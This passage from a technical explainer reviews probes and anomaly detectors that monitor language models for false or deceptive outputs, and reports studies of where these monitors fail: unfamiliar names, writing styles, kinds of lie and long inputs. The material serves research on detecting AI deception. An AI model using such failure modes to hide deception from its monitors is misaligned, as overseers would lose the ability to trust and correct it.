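Here Σ is their covariance matrix. A displacement of 1 adds 100 to d² along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 0.04 along one with a standard deviation of 5. A feature that never varied in the trusted data, such as "not" in a set of affirmative sentences, can therefore stand out clearly. The distance can also detect unusual combinations, such as close association in a false statement when it had previously appeared only in true ones. Computing the distance doesn't require labels, and *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies it to unlabelled data from frozen encoders.

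Early results were very good. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned 24 models to judge sums correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice, but as if the first digit of every sum should be one higher when it mentioned Bob. They trained probes on Alice's easy problems and combined the probe logits from all layers into one vector per problem. The Mahalanobis distance of these vectors separated Bob's hard problems from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.98 to 0.996, depending on the kind of probe.

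But a detector could rely on the names, since every trusted example mentioned Alice. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used 16 names for each kind of character and tested on names that hadn't appeared in the trusted data. On Mistral 7B, varying the names made detection as hard or harder on every task except modular addition. Detectors that used distances between activations had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B.

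Results also varied greatly by task. For Llama, the detectors averaged 0.89 to 0.97 on arithmetic but about 0.49 on city populations and 0.53 on sentiment, although the model had learned to answer differently for the two kinds of character on both of those tasks. No detector worked on all the models and tasks.

The detector flags anomalies, which aren't necessarily errors. For Mistral, its AUROC was 0.828 on questions where both characters would give the same answer and 0.790 where they would differ. It was therefore mostly responding to the type of character rather than to wrong answers, so it would send many correct predictions for review.

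Anomaly detection can also miss errors that leave the activations looking normal. In the satellite-image experiments, the encoders whose activations changed least when images were corrupted tended to produce the most overconfident probes. Anomaly detection works best on inputs unlike the training data, and catching errors there suggests that the probe was extrapolating. It doesn't identify the correct label or show whether the network encodes that label.

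### Choosing a better layer

Mallen and Belrose also tried to prevent errors through their choice of layer. In later layers, probes trained on Alice's problems often switched to tracking Bob's answers when his name appeared. Probes on middle layers tracked the correct answer more reliably. They therefore used the earliest layer where the AUROC on familiar data reached at least 95% of the best layer's improvement over chance. With this rule, difference-of-means probes trained on Alice's easy problems had an average AUROC of 0.81 on Bob's hard ones.

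The same rule would be risky for negation. If plain city statements were the familiar data, the rule would probably choose a layer around layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, where probes rank negated statements backwards.

### Training on many datasets

Changing the training data can repair the direction itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, first trained a probe on TruthfulQA alone. It was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA items but only 54% accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 kinds of task and tested them on the same eight datasets, which covered three other kinds. The probes used the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The table gives average accuracy on the eight datasets for Llama-2-7B-chat.

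| Probe | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on 41 datasets | Test datasets also in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 54% | 69% | 79% |
| Difference of means | 51% | 70% | 72% |

Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 65% in the middle setting. The difference-of-means probe did better on two other models, with 74% for Llama-2-13B-chat and 77% for Mistral-7B.

Variety mattered much more than volume. With 10 examples from each dataset, the probes did about as well as with 800. The earlier example of a confounder explains why this could happen. A probe trained on one dataset had the logit z = t + 4c, where t was truth and c was association. Suppose there are K equally large datasets, each with its own confounder of the same strength, and the confounders lie along perpendicular directions. A difference-of-means probe averages them, so the contribution of any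 one confounder shrinks:

z = t + (4/K)c

In a cluster where one of these confounders has the opposite sign from truth, c = −t. With one dataset, the logit is −3t and the ranking is reversed. With four it is 0, and with ten it is 0.6t, so the ranking is correct. Adding more examples to each dataset doesn't change these results.

Averaging across datasets doesn't reduce a confounder they all share. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo to write false answers for many of their datasets, including TriviaQA, one of the test sets. A probe could therefore gain some accuracy by detecting machine-written answers. That wouldn't explain its success on multiple-choice science questions, where the wrong answers came with the dataset.

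The last column suggests that dataset-specific cues still matter. Logistic regression gained ten percentage points when training included the test datasets, while difference-of-means gained about one. On XSum, a summarisation dataset, logistic regression rose from 64% to 90%. Training on more datasets reduces the influence of such cues when they differ between datasets, but it can't supply information that the model lacks or make a nonlinear encoding linear. Accuracy also depends on the cutoff, so some remaining errors may come from shifted scores.

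### Separate probes for different deceptions

A single probe may still do better on some kinds of input at the expense of others. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested this for deception using Apollo's method, which puts the same facts after an honest or a dishonest instruction. They wrote new instruction pairs, some for specific kinds of deception, such as concealment, evasion and lying under pressure. They then tested the probes on ten datasets with Gemma 2 9B.

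Apollo's original instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on validation examples, reached 0.721, a gain of 0.032. Choosing the best deception-specific probe for each dataset after seeing the results gave 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the original instructions.

Part of the larger gain comes from choosing the best probe on the same data used to score it. When Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, the probe that did best on one half also did best on the other 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. So the differences between probes are partly real, but picking the right one in advance is uncertain. On artificial datasets with a known kind of deception, the probe for that kind beat the original probe in 12 of 16 cases and ranked in the top three in 8.

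AUROC rose most, from 0.374 to 0.697, on questions from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about the company's faulty software. The original probe scored this answer as deceptive, perhaps because a truthful answer didn't suit the role. A probe trained with instructions about overt lies scored it as honest.

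Probes trained on examples from the test datasets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Each of these nine therefore had a suitable linear direction, though it may have relied on cues specific to the dataset. This suggests that poor training data was more of a problem than nonlinear encoding. It doesn't establish that deception always needs separate probes, because all the instruction pairs left the facts unchanged. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a probe against several confounders, and it handled a range of roles with one direction.

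Using many probes also raises the number of false alarms. If 16 probes each flag 1% of honest replies independently, together they flag about 15%. The increase would be smaller here, because many of the probes' scores were strongly correlated.

Choosing a probe for a new kind of case usually requires labelled examples. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) proves that a probe's AUROC rises almost linearly with its similarity to a reference probe trained on the new data, provided the classes are balanced and their scores are bell-shaped. But anyone with enough labels to train the reference probe could use that probe instead.

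### Varying the style

If errors come from writing style, adding variety within one task can work better than collecting more tasks. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data but failed badly when the style changed. Training on varied styles raised the mean AUROC to between 0.979 and 0.983 on styles left out of training. Larger models had seemed more fragile, but Kumar attributes this to narrow training data because the fix worked at both 4 and 27 billion parameters.

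This is good evidence that the information was still present after the style changed and that the original w was the problem. But Kumar also found failures of transfer between domains, and success on new styles doesn't show that varied styles fix those failures.

Kumar rejects the idea that a single direction encodes deception, because one direction reached only 0.61 to 0.80 while probes using five or more recovered the signal. A linear probe could still work. If the final classifier adds up its scores along those directions, the result is one weighted sum of the activation's entries.

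Removing directions from the activations may also help. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports that when only a few of the main directions of variation in the training activations were kept, probes performed almost as well on three other deception datasets as probes trained on those datasets. If the discarded directions contained the confounders, that would explain the improvement. Choosing which directions to keep is difficult, but a language model identified some of the useful ones by reading the examples with the highest and lowest activations along each direction.

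More flexible detectors have similar trouble with unfamiliar lies. Researchers at Anthropic fine-tuned whole language models to detect their own lies in 12 settings. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones. The detectors weren't linear probes, so a linear readout can't explain that gap.

Fixing some errors requires changing how the probe combines tokens. Kramár and colleagues found that probes for detecting misuse of Gemini performed poorly when inputs became much longer, and that broad generalisation required both a suitable probe design and diverse training data. Long inputs worsen the averaging problem seen in Apollo's probe, where harmless tokens can outweigh a few suspicious ones. More varied training data may improve the individual scores, but taking the maximum over short stretches of text would directly address the averaging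 problem.
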